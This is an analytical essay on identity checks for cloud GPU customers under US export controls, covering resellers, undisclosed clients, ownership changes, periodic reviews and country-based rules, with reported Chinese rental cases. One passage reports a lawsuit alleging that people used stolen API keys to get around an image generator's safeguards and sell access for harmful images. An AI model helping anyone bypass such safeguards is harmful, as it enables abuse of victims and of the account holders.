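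The order doesn't bind the reseller, so she must either ask the Polish authorities for help, which can take months, or hope the reseller cooperates. The proposal would improve her chances, since the reseller would have verified the agency. But the request can still fail if the Warsaw reseller shares one server among several customers and doesn't log who was using which part of it, because nothing would then connect the verified name to the machine.

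If the reseller names the agency, the request goes to the agency in Tbilisi, which the proposal probably doesn't cover. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person "who has established an account with a U.S. IaaS provider" to rent the product to others. The agency's account is with the Polish reseller, so read literally, the proposal doesn't require anyone to make the agency verify the intruder's identity. Executive Order 13984 mentions foreign sub-lessees, which gives the department some basis for extending the duty further down the chain. A cloud company could also address the gap itself by requiring its resellers to sell only to final customers.

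Requests about hardware run into the same problem. In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents showing that a Shanghai data center had one of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, which can't legally be shipped to China without a US license. A public warranty database listed Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, as the manufacturer. Bloomberg gave Gigabyte the rack's serial number and asked who had bought it and when. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Bloomberg couldn't compel an answer, so its inquiry stopped there.

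A chip seller is in a stronger position under the remote access rule, because it must obtain the checks a data center runs on its customers before it ships, and a data center that refuses may not get its chips. The seller doesn't need a court order, but it has less leverage over a data center that already has all the chips it wants.

The expected checks identify who owns or controls the data center's customers, so they could also miss a reseller's clients. If two people in Singapore own the reseller, the data center can identify them correctly without learning anything about the clients. But the rule also covers access through an intermediary, so the data center has to ask the reseller whom it is renting for. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can bring a data center within the license requirement even in an allied country.

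### Chinese companies that rented through third countries

Some large rentals by Chinese companies have become public, mostly through journalists and company filings. The clearest involve no false identities.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway, through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Nscale, the British cloud company that provided them, got $24 million of its $33 million revenue in 2025 from this customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, the Financial Times described the deal as legal. The deal became public only when Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States, and Spring's name appeared in a supporting loan agreement, not in the main document.

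The National Law Review uses a figure of about 36,000 TPP per chip for the B200. At that figure, the rental comes to nearly seven times the threshold in the remote access rule, so ByteDance's rental will need a license to continue unless the company uses the chips only for an exempt recommender system.

Tencent, another Chinese technology company, used a Japanese provider, Datasection, which had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers. In July 2025, Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 B200 chips for a site near Osaka. It paid $272 million for them and signed a $406 million contract with an unnamed customer, which the Financial Times identified as Tencent, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. A second deal, for $800 million, covered a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000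 of the newer B300 chips cost $521 million. A Tokyo company, NowNaw, acted as intermediary, which the sources said was a way to protect data.

The Osaka chips alone amount to 15 times the new threshold. Everyone involved said they were following the law, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says such rentals were open to Chinese companies before November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule might have stopped the rentals, but the Trump administration had abandoned it two months before the Osaka contract.

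If BIS is right that its 2023 rule covers a data center's primary user, Datasection's supplier may have needed a license all along, because the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the only user of the data center near Osaka. Datasection says the Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips. If the department did so knowing who the tenant was, a retroactive penalty would look unfair. It is less clear whether the rule covers the Norwegian case. Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue, but the test concerns a share of a data center's computing power, and customers don't all pay the same price.

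The Megaspeed case is larger and much less clear. Internal records that Reuters reviewed show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. One entry records a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

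The records, as reported, don't give the number of chips, but the price allows an estimate. The 440 systems cost about $3.5 million each, enough to buy more than 60 chips at the roughly $54,000 per chip that Datasection paid. The systems were therefore probably racks of 72 chips, which would make this order nearly 32,000 chips, at least 95 times the threshold.

The records also don't identify who used the computing power, or show that Chinese companies reached it remotely or that any hardware went to China. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been plainly illegal, unlike renting them to Apex in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US authorities had disclosed no charges against it by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

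An ownership check on Megaspeed would have shown little. It belongs to Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, and both companies list only Singapore citizens as officers, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Megaspeed's accounts were more revealing, because they showed its assets growing from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, which ought to make any supplier ask where the money came from.

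Apex, a Megaspeed customer, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia, and took a claim on some of their assets as security. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business to Apex, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that such prepayments are common, so they don't prove that Apex ran any of these companies. But a lender with a claim on a whole business can have a lot of influence over it, which a list of shareholders wouldn't show.

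Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records and at least five months after the Commerce Department began investigating. The department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing makes it very difficult for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but its effect on Apex is less clear. Apex buys computing capacity for Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. For a customer that rents computing power, the remote access rule is probably a more direct obstacle than the Entity List. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

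### Who should hold the customer's details

In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the proposed rule ignored how companies sell cloud services. The owner of the machines may have no reason to hold the contact or payment details of a reseller's customers, because the reseller deals with them and collects the money. Resellers also guard their customer lists, because a supplier that had the list could approach those customers itself. The Coalition said that forced sharing would cause "significant commercial harm", and asked BIS to divide responsibilities more finely among the companies in the supply chain.

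The Coalition is right that upstream providers often lack this information, but the proposal doesn't clearly require them to have it. If a provider's customer is whoever holds an account with it, the provider verifies the reseller and the reseller verifies its own customers, and neither has to hand over a customer list. BIS could settle this for American resellers with one sentence in a final rule.

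The objection is stronger for foreign resellers, because an American provider would have to ensure that they carry out checks it can't see. Contracts can partly address this. Katten advises data centers to prohibit use and resale by restricted companies, to have customers state what they will do with the machines, including whether they will train models, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. A provider could put similar terms in a reseller's contract and require the reseller to answer questions about a particular machine within a few days.

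An audit needn't expose the customer list either. An independent auditor could examine a sample of customer files at the reseller's office and tell the provider only how many were in order. This would catch a reseller that neglects its checks generally, but it would be much less likely to catch one that skips them for a few favored clients. If 10 of a reseller's 1,000 customers have no proper file and the auditor picks 50 files at random, the chance of finding any of the 10 is only about 40 percent. The auditor should therefore check all the largest customers and sample the rest.

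Private lenders already impose terms like these. Macquarie, which lent Nscale $105 million, required it to monitor how ByteDance's subsidiary used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach export controls. Nscale also had an outside firm investigate both the subsidiary and its parent. A rental of that size can cover the cost of such checks, but this example doesn't show whether a reseller with thousands of small customers could.

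Contract terms help only if the provider is willing to enforce them. A company that gets 73 percent of its revenue from one customer will find reasons to believe that customer. High demand for computing power makes it easier for providers to drop a customer, as when Bridge passed all of Megaspeed's capacity to another tenant. Datasection kept the right to cancel if US rules changed, and expected that replacing its customer would stop operations for about a week at worst. If demand falls, providers will have more reason to keep customers they have doubts about.

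The Coalition also wanted to limit the definition of "reseller" to businesses that resell with the provider's express permission. Providers would then not have to supervise people who rent out machines without telling them, which is fair, since a provider can't supervise a business it doesn't know about. But a hacker may prefer such a seller. A better rule would require providers to act on secret resale only once they discover it.

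Its other limit would exclude companies that rent servers to build their own product, provided users can't run software of their choosing on it. This is sensible for a photo-editing website, whose users never get anything like a server. It works less well for a company that trains AI models to order. The client might send data and instructions and receive a finished model without using a server directly, and the company would not be a reseller under the Coalition's definition. The remote access rule can cover such work.

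## Account holders and actual users

A cloud company can verify a customer correctly and still not know whose work its machines are doing. Suppose Corran Data, an invented consultancy in Dublin, rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Finland for four months. The company exists, and its two Irish founders own all of it. It isn't a reseller, because nobody outside the firm will log in. But its engineers will spend the four months training a model for a manufacturer in Shenzhen, which will then receive the finished model.

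Corran is the account holder. The actual user is whoever directs the work, which here is largely the manufacturer, since it decided what to build and Corran's engineers decide only how to build it. Who gets the result also matters. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells companies to ask both who the contractual customer is and "who ultimately benefits" from the computing. The party that directs the work usually benefits from it, but not always. A charity might train a flood-forecasting model on its own initiative and give it to a foreign weather service, which would benefit without having directed the work.

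### Employees, clients, borrowers and thieves

A large company may have hundreds of people working under one account. When an engineer at a carmaker runs crash simulations for her employer, the carmaker is the actual user, even though the login is hers. The same is true of a freelance contractor who follows the carmaker's instructions. If he runs his own jobs on the account at the weekend, he becomes the actual user, but the provider sees the same login. This change of user rarely matters for controlling large AI rentals, but it matters a great deal for tracing an attack, and the carmaker's records may be the only ones that connect the login to a person.

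Work for an undisclosed client, like Corran's, usually involves no deception. Advertising agencies and research contractors do it routinely, and their contracts often forbid them to name the client. The provider doesn't know about the client because it didn't ask when the account holder signed up.

An account holder can also lend the account to someone else, as a favor or for money. Banks have the same problem with "money mules", people who let others move money through their accounts. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, records tens of thousands of suspected cases a year. A mule passes the bank's identity check easily, because the documents he shows are genuine and his own.

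When someone steals credentials, the account holder doesn't know that anyone else is using the account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It said it had discovered in July that someone was misusing its customers' API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other, to reach AI models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft alleged that the group took keys from several paying customers, including American companies, got around the safeguards on an image generator and sold access to others. It said the buyers could then make harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

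Microsoft could not have prevented this by checking those customers' passports, because the customers and their keys were genuine. A check at sign-up establishes who first received the keys, but anyone who copies them later can also use them.

The security company Sysdig described a similar theft in May 2024. Intruders took cloud credentials from a system running outdated software and used them to reach hosted AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if the thief used the models at full capacity.

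Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips, and most customers would notice the bill if someone did this on their account. Stolen accounts are therefore poorly suited to training large models and much better suited to a hacker's small, short jobs. So stolen credentials mainly weaken the case for using identity checks to trace attacks. Stricter checks at sign-up could also encourage theft, since a verified account is worth more to someone who can't open one.

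### Training a model "for or on behalf of" someone else

In May 2025, well before the remote access rule, BIS addressed work for clients in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned exporters that they might need a license to supply a cloud provider if they knew the provider would train models "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in a restricted country. The warning also applied to providers that already had the chips and began using them this way, and to Americans who supported such training.

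A company acts on behalf of another when it acts as that company's agent, as Corran does for the manufacturer. "For" is wider, and could include work that someone else merely benefits from. The 2024 proposed rule used similar words in its reporting duty, which covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" foreign persons who might be training large models. But its identity checks covered only the account holder and the account holder's owners.

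The policy statement was narrower than the phrase suggests, because it applied only if the exporter also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It might cover the satellite-imaging company in Kuala Lumpur if the company trained a model for the Chinese navy's intelligence staff. It would not cover Corran if the manufacturer only wants to predict when its machines will break down.

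That condition counts against BIS's later claim that some remote access had required a license since 2023. A company that read the policy statement could reasonably conclude that it needed no license to train an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese client. If BIS already believed that such training could require a license, the policy statement was an obvious place to say so.

The remote access rule drops the condition about weapons and military intelligence. It covers permitted customers that train or supply models for a restricted company, as well as those that only help to train such models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). WilmerHale expects companies to have to look more closely at such "more attenuated customers" as a result.

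Corran's 1,000 chips exceed the rule's threshold by about a third. The Finnish data center would therefore need a license to rent them to Corran if it knew about the manufacturer, or thought it highly probable that Corran had such a client. If Corran were also working for a Dutch client on the same machines, it would be harder to say how much of the rental counted. Legal 500 points out that customers may share computing resources and that work can move between connected data centers, so the Finnish data center might need Corran's help to work out the split.

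The rule on "supplying" a model extends beyond actual users. Suppose Corran trains a model on its own initiative and then sells a copy to the manufacturer. The manufacturer made no decisions about the training, but the rule can still apply if the data center knew that Corran planned the sale. The case for applying it is weaker if nobody expected the sale, because the license requirement depends on knowledge.

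It is less clear what happens if Corran publishes the model for anyone to download, because some Chinese company will almost certainly use it. If publishing a model counted as supplying it, data centers abroad might need a license to host the training of almost any large open model. BIS probably didn't intend this, and it should say so in a final rule.

A small job for a restricted client could also be a problem under the older 2023 section. BIS applies that section to the primary user of a data center, but Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes the test as whether a customer is the exclusive or primary user "of the item". If the item is a single server, a Chinese customer that rents one whole server meets the test, however small the rental. Steptoe therefore wonders whether companies can still rent whole servers to Chinese customers. BIS's explanation refers to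 "total compute", which fits the data center reading better.

### An investor's model and a finished application

An investor can direct a company's work without logging in or owning much of the company. Suppose a pharmaceutical group in Beijing buys 5 percent of a Toronto start-up that designs proteins. If the group only urges the start-up to grow faster, the start-up is still the actual user, since most investors have opinions about the business. But if the group will pay only after the start-up has trained a particular model and delivered a copy, the group is ordering a model and paying for it with an investment instead of a fee.

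An ownership check would find the same 5 percent in both cases. They differ only in the investment contract, which a cloud provider normally has no reason to see. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS expects checks to cover ownership, control and "other involvement" by persons from restricted countries. By that description, a data center should ask about such a contract.

The actual user is easier to identify when the account holder offers a finished application, at least when its customers are small. Suppose a Lisbon company rents GPUs in Spain to run a translation service, and a Chinese exporter uses it to translate contracts. The Lisbon company is the actual user, because the exporter chooses the text but not the software. If the exporter counted as the user, every visitor to a cloud-hosted website would be a cloud customer too.

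The answer is less certain if a Shanghai bank buys so much translation that the Lisbon company reserves 800 H100s for it. The bank has no direct access to the servers, but the chips reserved for it exceed the threshold. The rule covers indirect access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned with computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The Spanish data center would be wise to ask whether the Lisbon company reserves capacity for any single client, though it needn't ask about ordinary subscribers.

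### What a provider could ask

No passport or share register will reveal Corran's client, so Corran has to disclose it.

The lightest duty would be to name the account's administrators (the people who can add users and approve spending) and verify the identity of at least one. That would give an investigator someone to question and the provider someone to call about a strange bill. But Corran's own staff administer its account, so an investigator would learn nothing about the manufacturer from their names.

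A signed statement of the end user and purpose would cover the client directly. Swiss banks have long used a form on which customers name the person who really owns the money, and a deliberately false answer can be a crime. International anti-money-laundering standards also treat the person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted" as a beneficial owner. A cloud provider could similarly ask who ordered the work, who will receive the result, and where those parties and their ultimate parent companies are headquartered. Corran would probably answer truthfully if it believed the work was lawful.

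But Corran's contract might forbid it to name the client. Corran could give only the client's country, which the provider couldn't verify. Accepting that answer for a large rental would be risky under the remote access rule. Steptoe reads the rule as treating missing information from the ultimate end user as a warning sign, just like missing information from the data center. For smaller rentals, a reasonable compromise would be for Corran to state the country, keep the client's name on file and produce it if a court orders it.

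A dishonest consultancy would sign a false statement, but that would still give the provider grounds to close the account. Legal 500 warns that a name, an address and an end-use certificate may no longer be enough, and that exporters may also need reliable information about the computing the customer plans to do.

The provider can also compare the statement with later use. Suppose a customer says it needs 16 GPUs to sort medical images. Six weeks later it is running 1,200 GPUs around the clock, and a company it never mentioned is paying the bill. The provider should ask for an explanation and refuse further capacity until it gets one. There may be a good explanation, such as a new contract or a merger, so closing the account immediately would be too harsh.

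Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one condition of an American license to export certain chips to China is that the recipient uses "rigorous" customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. A recipient that only collects signed statements, without checking who uses the chips, would struggle to meet that condition.

The three duties help with different problems:

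| Situation | Named administrators | Signed statement | Follow-up from billing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor runs private jobs on a company account | Someone at the company can check its login records | Little help | Only if the jobs are large |
| Consultancy works for an undisclosed client | Little help | Reveals the client if the consultancy is honest | Only if the client pays the bill or the use looks odd |
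| Customer lends the account | Someone has to answer for the account | The customer must disclose the loan or lie | Possible if the borrower's use differs from the customer's |
| Thief uses stolen credentials | The provider knows whom to call | No help | Often, through unexpected spending |

### Monitoring the work or only the bill

A provider could try to check a customer's statement by inspecting what runs on the machines. The privacy objection is that this would expose patient records, source code and unreleased products to the provider's staff, and perhaps to the government. Some customers encrypt their data partly to prevent such access. A law requiring inspection would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because courts can treat a private company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent.

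Heim and colleagues reply in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already hold much of the necessary information. Providers charge by the type and number of chips and the hours of use, so they can estimate a customer's computing use without opening its files. In the example of the medical images, the provider needed only the bill and the payer's name.

However, billing data can't show whom the work is for. Corran's four months on 1,000 chips would produce the same bills if the client were in Rotterdam. Inspecting the work would take away much of customers' privacy and might still not identify the client, because years of readings from factory machines may not contain the factory owner's name.

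Corran's own paperwork is better evidence. Corran has a contract with the manufacturer, an invoice and probably a record of where it sent the finished model. An auditor could examine those documents without seeing the training data, and a provider could make such an audit a condition of its largest rentals.

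## Existing accounts and changes of control

A rule that applies only when a customer opens an account leaves out everyone who already has one. The provider's information also goes out of date, because a company can change owners after it passes the checks.

### Customers who signed up before the rule

Suppose a large provider has 400,000 accounts when a verification rule takes effect, and each year a fifth of the remaining accounts close. If the rule covers only new accounts, about 205,000 of the old ones will still be open and unverified after three years, and about 131,000 after five. Most will belong to ordinary, established businesses. But a hacker who already has an account would have good reason to keep it, and old accounts would become more valuable to people who couldn't pass the new check.

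Executive Order 13984 calls for standards that cover maintaining existing accounts as well as opening new ones. Under the 2024 proposed rule, providers would therefore collect identifying details from existing customers too. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated what the checks would cost, it counted only the new accounts each provider opens in a year.

The omission matters for a large provider. If 30 percent of the 400,000 old accounts belong to foreign customers, the provider would have to verify 120,000 customers. At the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 each, that would cost about $4.7 million and take 40,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 people. A large cloud company could afford this, but it would first have to work out which accounts are foreign, and it may have little more than an email address and a payment method for some of them.

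Dormant accounts are a smaller gap. The proposal would let providers delete identity records two years after a customer last used an account, so a customer who came back later might have a working login but no identity record. BIS asked whether foreign customers in that position should have to give their details again. There seems to be little reason to exempt them.

### What the American rules require after sign-up

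Under the 2024 proposal, a new beneficial owner would go through the same procedures as the person who opened the account, and each provider's program would have to explain how it would ensure this. The proposal sets no date for rechecking existing customers. Each year, a provider would have to review and update its program and certify it to the department, but it could do so while relying on ownership details that were five years old.

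The remote access rule deals with change more directly, because it treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a license. According to Jones Day, suppliers must warn recipients that whoever uses or transfers the chips for a restricted purpose has to get the license. The data center operator therefore has the most reason to watch its customers. Suppliers have some reason to watch too, and the National Law Review advises them to consider whether their procedures would detect a change of use after delivery.

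A customer's sale to a Chinese company probably counts as a change of use, even though the same engineers may keep doing the same work on the same chips, because BIS defines the restricted use by where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This reading fits BIS's aim, as quoted in the National Law Review, of stopping companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The license requirement depends on the operator's knowledge, which an operator with no reason to suspect a sale would lack. Deliberately ignoring reports of the sale would make that defense much weaker.

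Restructuring can also take a customer out of the rule. Suppose Harrow Point's Shanghai parent sells 60 percent of it to the managers in Singapore. Harrow Point may no longer have a parent in a restricted country, though the ownership check would still flag the remaining 40 percent. Companies can also move their headquarters, as Manus, an AI company that began in China, did when it moved to Singapore in 2025. Some moves like this only change the paperwork, so before removing a restriction, a provider should ask who now appoints the directors and who receives the results of the work.

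A rule change can alter a customer's status even if its ownership stays the same. If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, companies at least half owned by listed parties will immediately become restricted. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) warns that suppliers with multi-year service contracts will need licenses once the suspension ends. It includes cloud hosting among the affected services if the customer gains access to controlled technology. Renting out a server doesn't by itself give such access, but supplying controlled software with it might. BIS could also list individual affiliates during the suspension, so a provider can't wait for the rule to return before collecting ownership details.

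### Fixed dates and triggering events

Banks have two ways of keeping customer information current. In a periodic review, the bank checks each customer again at fixed intervals. In an event-driven review, it checks after events such as a change of owner or an unusual payment.

Under the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which will apply from July 2027, banks and other covered businesses must update customer information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest. They must also update it when a customer's relevant circumstances change or when they learn a relevant fact about the customer.

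American banks recheck customers mainly in response to events. Since May 2018, the US customer due diligence rule has required them to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. The rule didn't require banks to check all their existing customers, and it sets no interval for updates. In February 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) relaxed it. A bank no longer has to identify the owners again each time the same company opens another account, unless it has learned something that casts doubt on the earlier information or its risk procedures call for a new check.

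The change spares companies a lot of repeated paperwork, but it also removes a regular chance for a bank to discover a new owner. A cloud provider would face the same tradeoff if it had to check a customer's owners whenever the customer opened another account.

Periodic review limits how long the provider's information can stay wrong, though most reviews will find that nothing has changed. Event-driven review can be much faster and cheaper, but only if someone tells the provider about the event or the provider can detect it.

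### A start-up that changes hands

Suppose Pellworth, a robotics company registered in Delaware and headquartered in Boston, rents 900 H100 chips in Ireland from an American cloud company. The chips total about 14 million TPP, above the threshold in the remote access rule. Pellworth keeps the same chips, engineers and logins all year.

In January, two American founders own the whole company. It is a US person with no foreign owner, so it passes every check.

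In May, a private investor who lives in Shenzhen buys 30 percent of Pellworth. The 2024 proposal would now require the provider to verify him as a foreign beneficial owner. The ownership check under the remote access rule flags him, but the rental needs no license because Pellworth is still headquartered in Boston and has no parent company.

In September, a large listed company headquartered in Shenzhen buys all the shares, including the 30 percent investor's. Pellworth now has an ultimate parent in a restricted country, so the data center operator needs a license to continue the rental. Under the 2024 proposal, however, the provider could have less to check than before the sale. Pellworth is still a US person, the investor no longer owns any shares, and there may be no individual who owns 25 percent of the buyer. In that case, the provider would have to verify someone only if a foreigner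 had substantial control.

The table shows when the provider would learn of each change, assuming that every change happens in the middle of the month.

| Kind of review | May investment | September acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up only | Never | Never |
| Every five years | After 56 months | After 52 months |
| Every year | After 8 months | After 4 months |
| Every three months | After 2 months | After 1 month |
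| Customer must report changes within 30 days | Within a month, if Pellworth complies | Within a month, if Pellworth complies |
| Provider watches its own account records | Probably never | When the payer or the administrators change |
| Provider watches company news | Only if someone announces it | Probably before the sale is complete |

Even with annual reviews, the strictest fixed interval in the EU regulation, a Chinese company would own the business using the cluster for four months before the next review. Running constantly for that long, 900 chips would provide about 2.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, to train its V3 model, one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024. Annual reviews can therefore be too infrequent for a large cluster, even if they seem frequent for a bank.

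A contract term would help more than a shorter interval. The provider could require Pellworth to give notice before any sale of control, and reserve the right to suspend the account if it doesn't. Commercial contracts often contain such clauses, and a buyer's lawyers usually look for them before the purchase. Advance notice would also give the operator time to apply for a license. To cover investments like the one in May, the provider could ask Pellworth to report any new owner whose stake exceeds a set percentage.

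Neither term works against a customer who conceals the change. A dishonest customer could also lie in response to a quarterly question about owners and parent companies, but the question would help catch changes that an honest company failed to report, for example because its new finance director had never read the cloud contract. Four short questionnaires a year are a small burden for a customer that spends more than $1 million a month on its account.

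### Suspending a running service

Refusing a new customer costs the provider a sale, but suspending an existing one can stop a hospital's booking system or an online shop, even though the customer may only have missed an email.

The 2024 proposal leaves most of these decisions to providers. Each provider's program would have to set out when a customer may keep using an account during verification, when the provider would close it after failed attempts, and how a legitimate customer could get a mistake corrected. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed no deadlines for ordinary customers but was much stricter with foreign resellers. An American provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had no working identification program. The reseller's honest customers would then need a new supplier, so the provider should at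 least offer to verify them and move them to their own accounts.

Pausing a large AI training job usually does less damage than stopping a website, because engineers save the state of the model at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, Pellworth's cluster costs about $43,000 a day, so a two-week pause would waste some $600,000 of capacity if the provider kept the chips reserved and charged for them. But Pellworth wouldn't lose the model unless the provider deleted it. The interruption would be much more serious if Pellworth used the chips to run a service for its own customers.

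How far the provider should go depends on what it knows. If a customer simply hasn't replied, the provider can refuse extra capacity, then telephone the administrators, and pause the machines only after a clear final deadline. Even then, it can keep the data and let the customer copy it. If the customer has given a false document, the provider has much less reason to wait. If the provider suspects a hacker, it should save its logs before asking any questions, because the hacker may destroy evidence.

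The operator in Ireland would have less freedom once it knew about the September acquisition. The remote access rule's 90-day period applies only to data centers that were already serving restricted companies when BIS published the rule, so the operator couldn't keep renting out all 900 chips while it waited for a license. But it might not have to switch everything off. By the National Law Review's figures, 757 H100s fall just below the threshold. If the data center had no other restricted customers and Pellworth used less than half of the data center's computing power, the operator could take back 143 chips and lawfully leave the rest running. This would be a strange result for a national security rule, though any fixed threshold produces cases like it.

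### Starting with the largest accounts

Experience with mobile phones suggests that many customers won't respond to a mass request for identification. In December 2020, the Nigerian government ordered telephone companies to link every number to a national identity number. After repeated extensions, it ordered them to block outgoing calls from unlinked numbers in April 2022. The press reported that this affected more than 70 million lines, over a third of those in use. Many were probably spare SIM cards, and some people had struggled to get an identity number at all, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people refused. Business customers with a running service to protect would probably respond much better.

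Business customers can still have trouble. When HSBC reviewed its British business customers in the late 2010s, owners of small firms complained that the bank had frozen their accounts, in some cases after they had sent the documents it wanted. There are few good figures on how many companies fail to answer such requests. The 2024 proposal would have produced some for cloud computing by having providers report each year how often they couldn't verify a foreign customer and how they resolved each case.

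A provider can limit the damage by contacting its largest customers first. Suppose 300 of the 120,000 foreign accounts in the earlier example rent more than 100 GPUs each, and one customer in ten fails to respond. If the provider wrote to everyone at once, 12,000 customers would not reply, and it could not practically telephone them all before the deadline. If it began with the 300, only 30 would not reply, and most of those probably already have a contact on its sales staff. The provider could also correct confusing instructions before sending them to everyone else.

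Checking the largest accounts first works well for controlling AI computing, because a few hundred checks would cover much of the relevant capacity. But the small servers that hackers use would be checked last, perhaps a year later. The provider could work through a second list at the same time, starting with foreign resellers, accounts that have drawn abuse complaints, and dormant accounts that suddenly become active. The remaining small customers could verify their identity when they next change a payment card or order another server, with a deadline for those who do neither.

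## Setting the checks by the customer's country

A provider that can't examine every customer closely can start with the largest accounts, or it can vary its checks by country, as banks have long done. Suppose companies in Canada, Kenya and Iran submit similar applications to rent 200 GPUs each. A provider using country-based checks might accept the Canadian company at once, ask the Kenyan one for more documents and refuse the Iranian one.

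A customer can be tied to several countries. Suppose an engineer with an Iranian passport lives in Toronto and runs the cloud account of a Singapore company that rents GPUs in Malaysia. The customer's country would be different depending on whether the check used her nationality, her residence, the company's headquarters or the location of the data center.

A customer's nationality is easy to prove with a passport but is a poor guide to whom the customer works for. Residence is a better guide to which police can question the customer and which government can apply pressure. The location of a company's headquarters usually shows which government can give the company orders, though companies can move. The location of the data center matters because someone there could resell the chips, but it doesn't show who rents them. Some rules combine these tests. The remote access rule, for example, has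 separate tests for where a chip designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to the National Law Review.

### Country groups and the abandoned tiers

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. An exporter of advanced chips looks up the buyer's group to learn whether it needs a license and whether BIS is likely to grant one. According to A&O Shearman, BIS applies a presumption of denial to most transactions involving restricted countries, and a presumption of approval to those involving Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover less serious concerns.

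In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some less powerful chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A buyer in Haiti, which is in the same country group as China, would still face a presumption of denial for those chips. Haiti is surely not a greater threat than China, so the ranking must reflect something besides danger, probably trade policy.

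The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies could have obtained advanced chips with few limits, while buyers in restricted countries could have obtained almost no chips. Every other country was in a middle tier, where the rule would have capped imports at roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data center operators that BIS had vetted. Because Spain was in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one, a company in Lisbon would have had to compete for a share of a national quota that didn't apply to an identical company in Madrid.

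The rules also depended on where an operator had its headquarters. A vetted operator from an allied country could build in middle-tier countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the stated aim was to supply "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

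Nobody can tell how well the tiers would have worked. Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though BIS enforced only part of it. The remote access rule formally rescinded the scheme, describing it as having "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

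### Five listed countries and the United Arab Emirates

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips go, not on where a cloud customer comes from. A Malaysian start-up can rent GPUs in Virginia as easily as before, but a supplier needs a license to sell it the same GPUs for a server room in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS decides these applications case by case. It considers how effective export controls are in the customer's country and how well the government there cooperates on enforcement, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A careful Thai buyer could therefore be denied a license because of weak Thai customs checks. An exception covers recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, even if their own location would otherwise count against them. In return, the supplier must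 report each month the parties, their ultimate parents, and the number and power of the chips.

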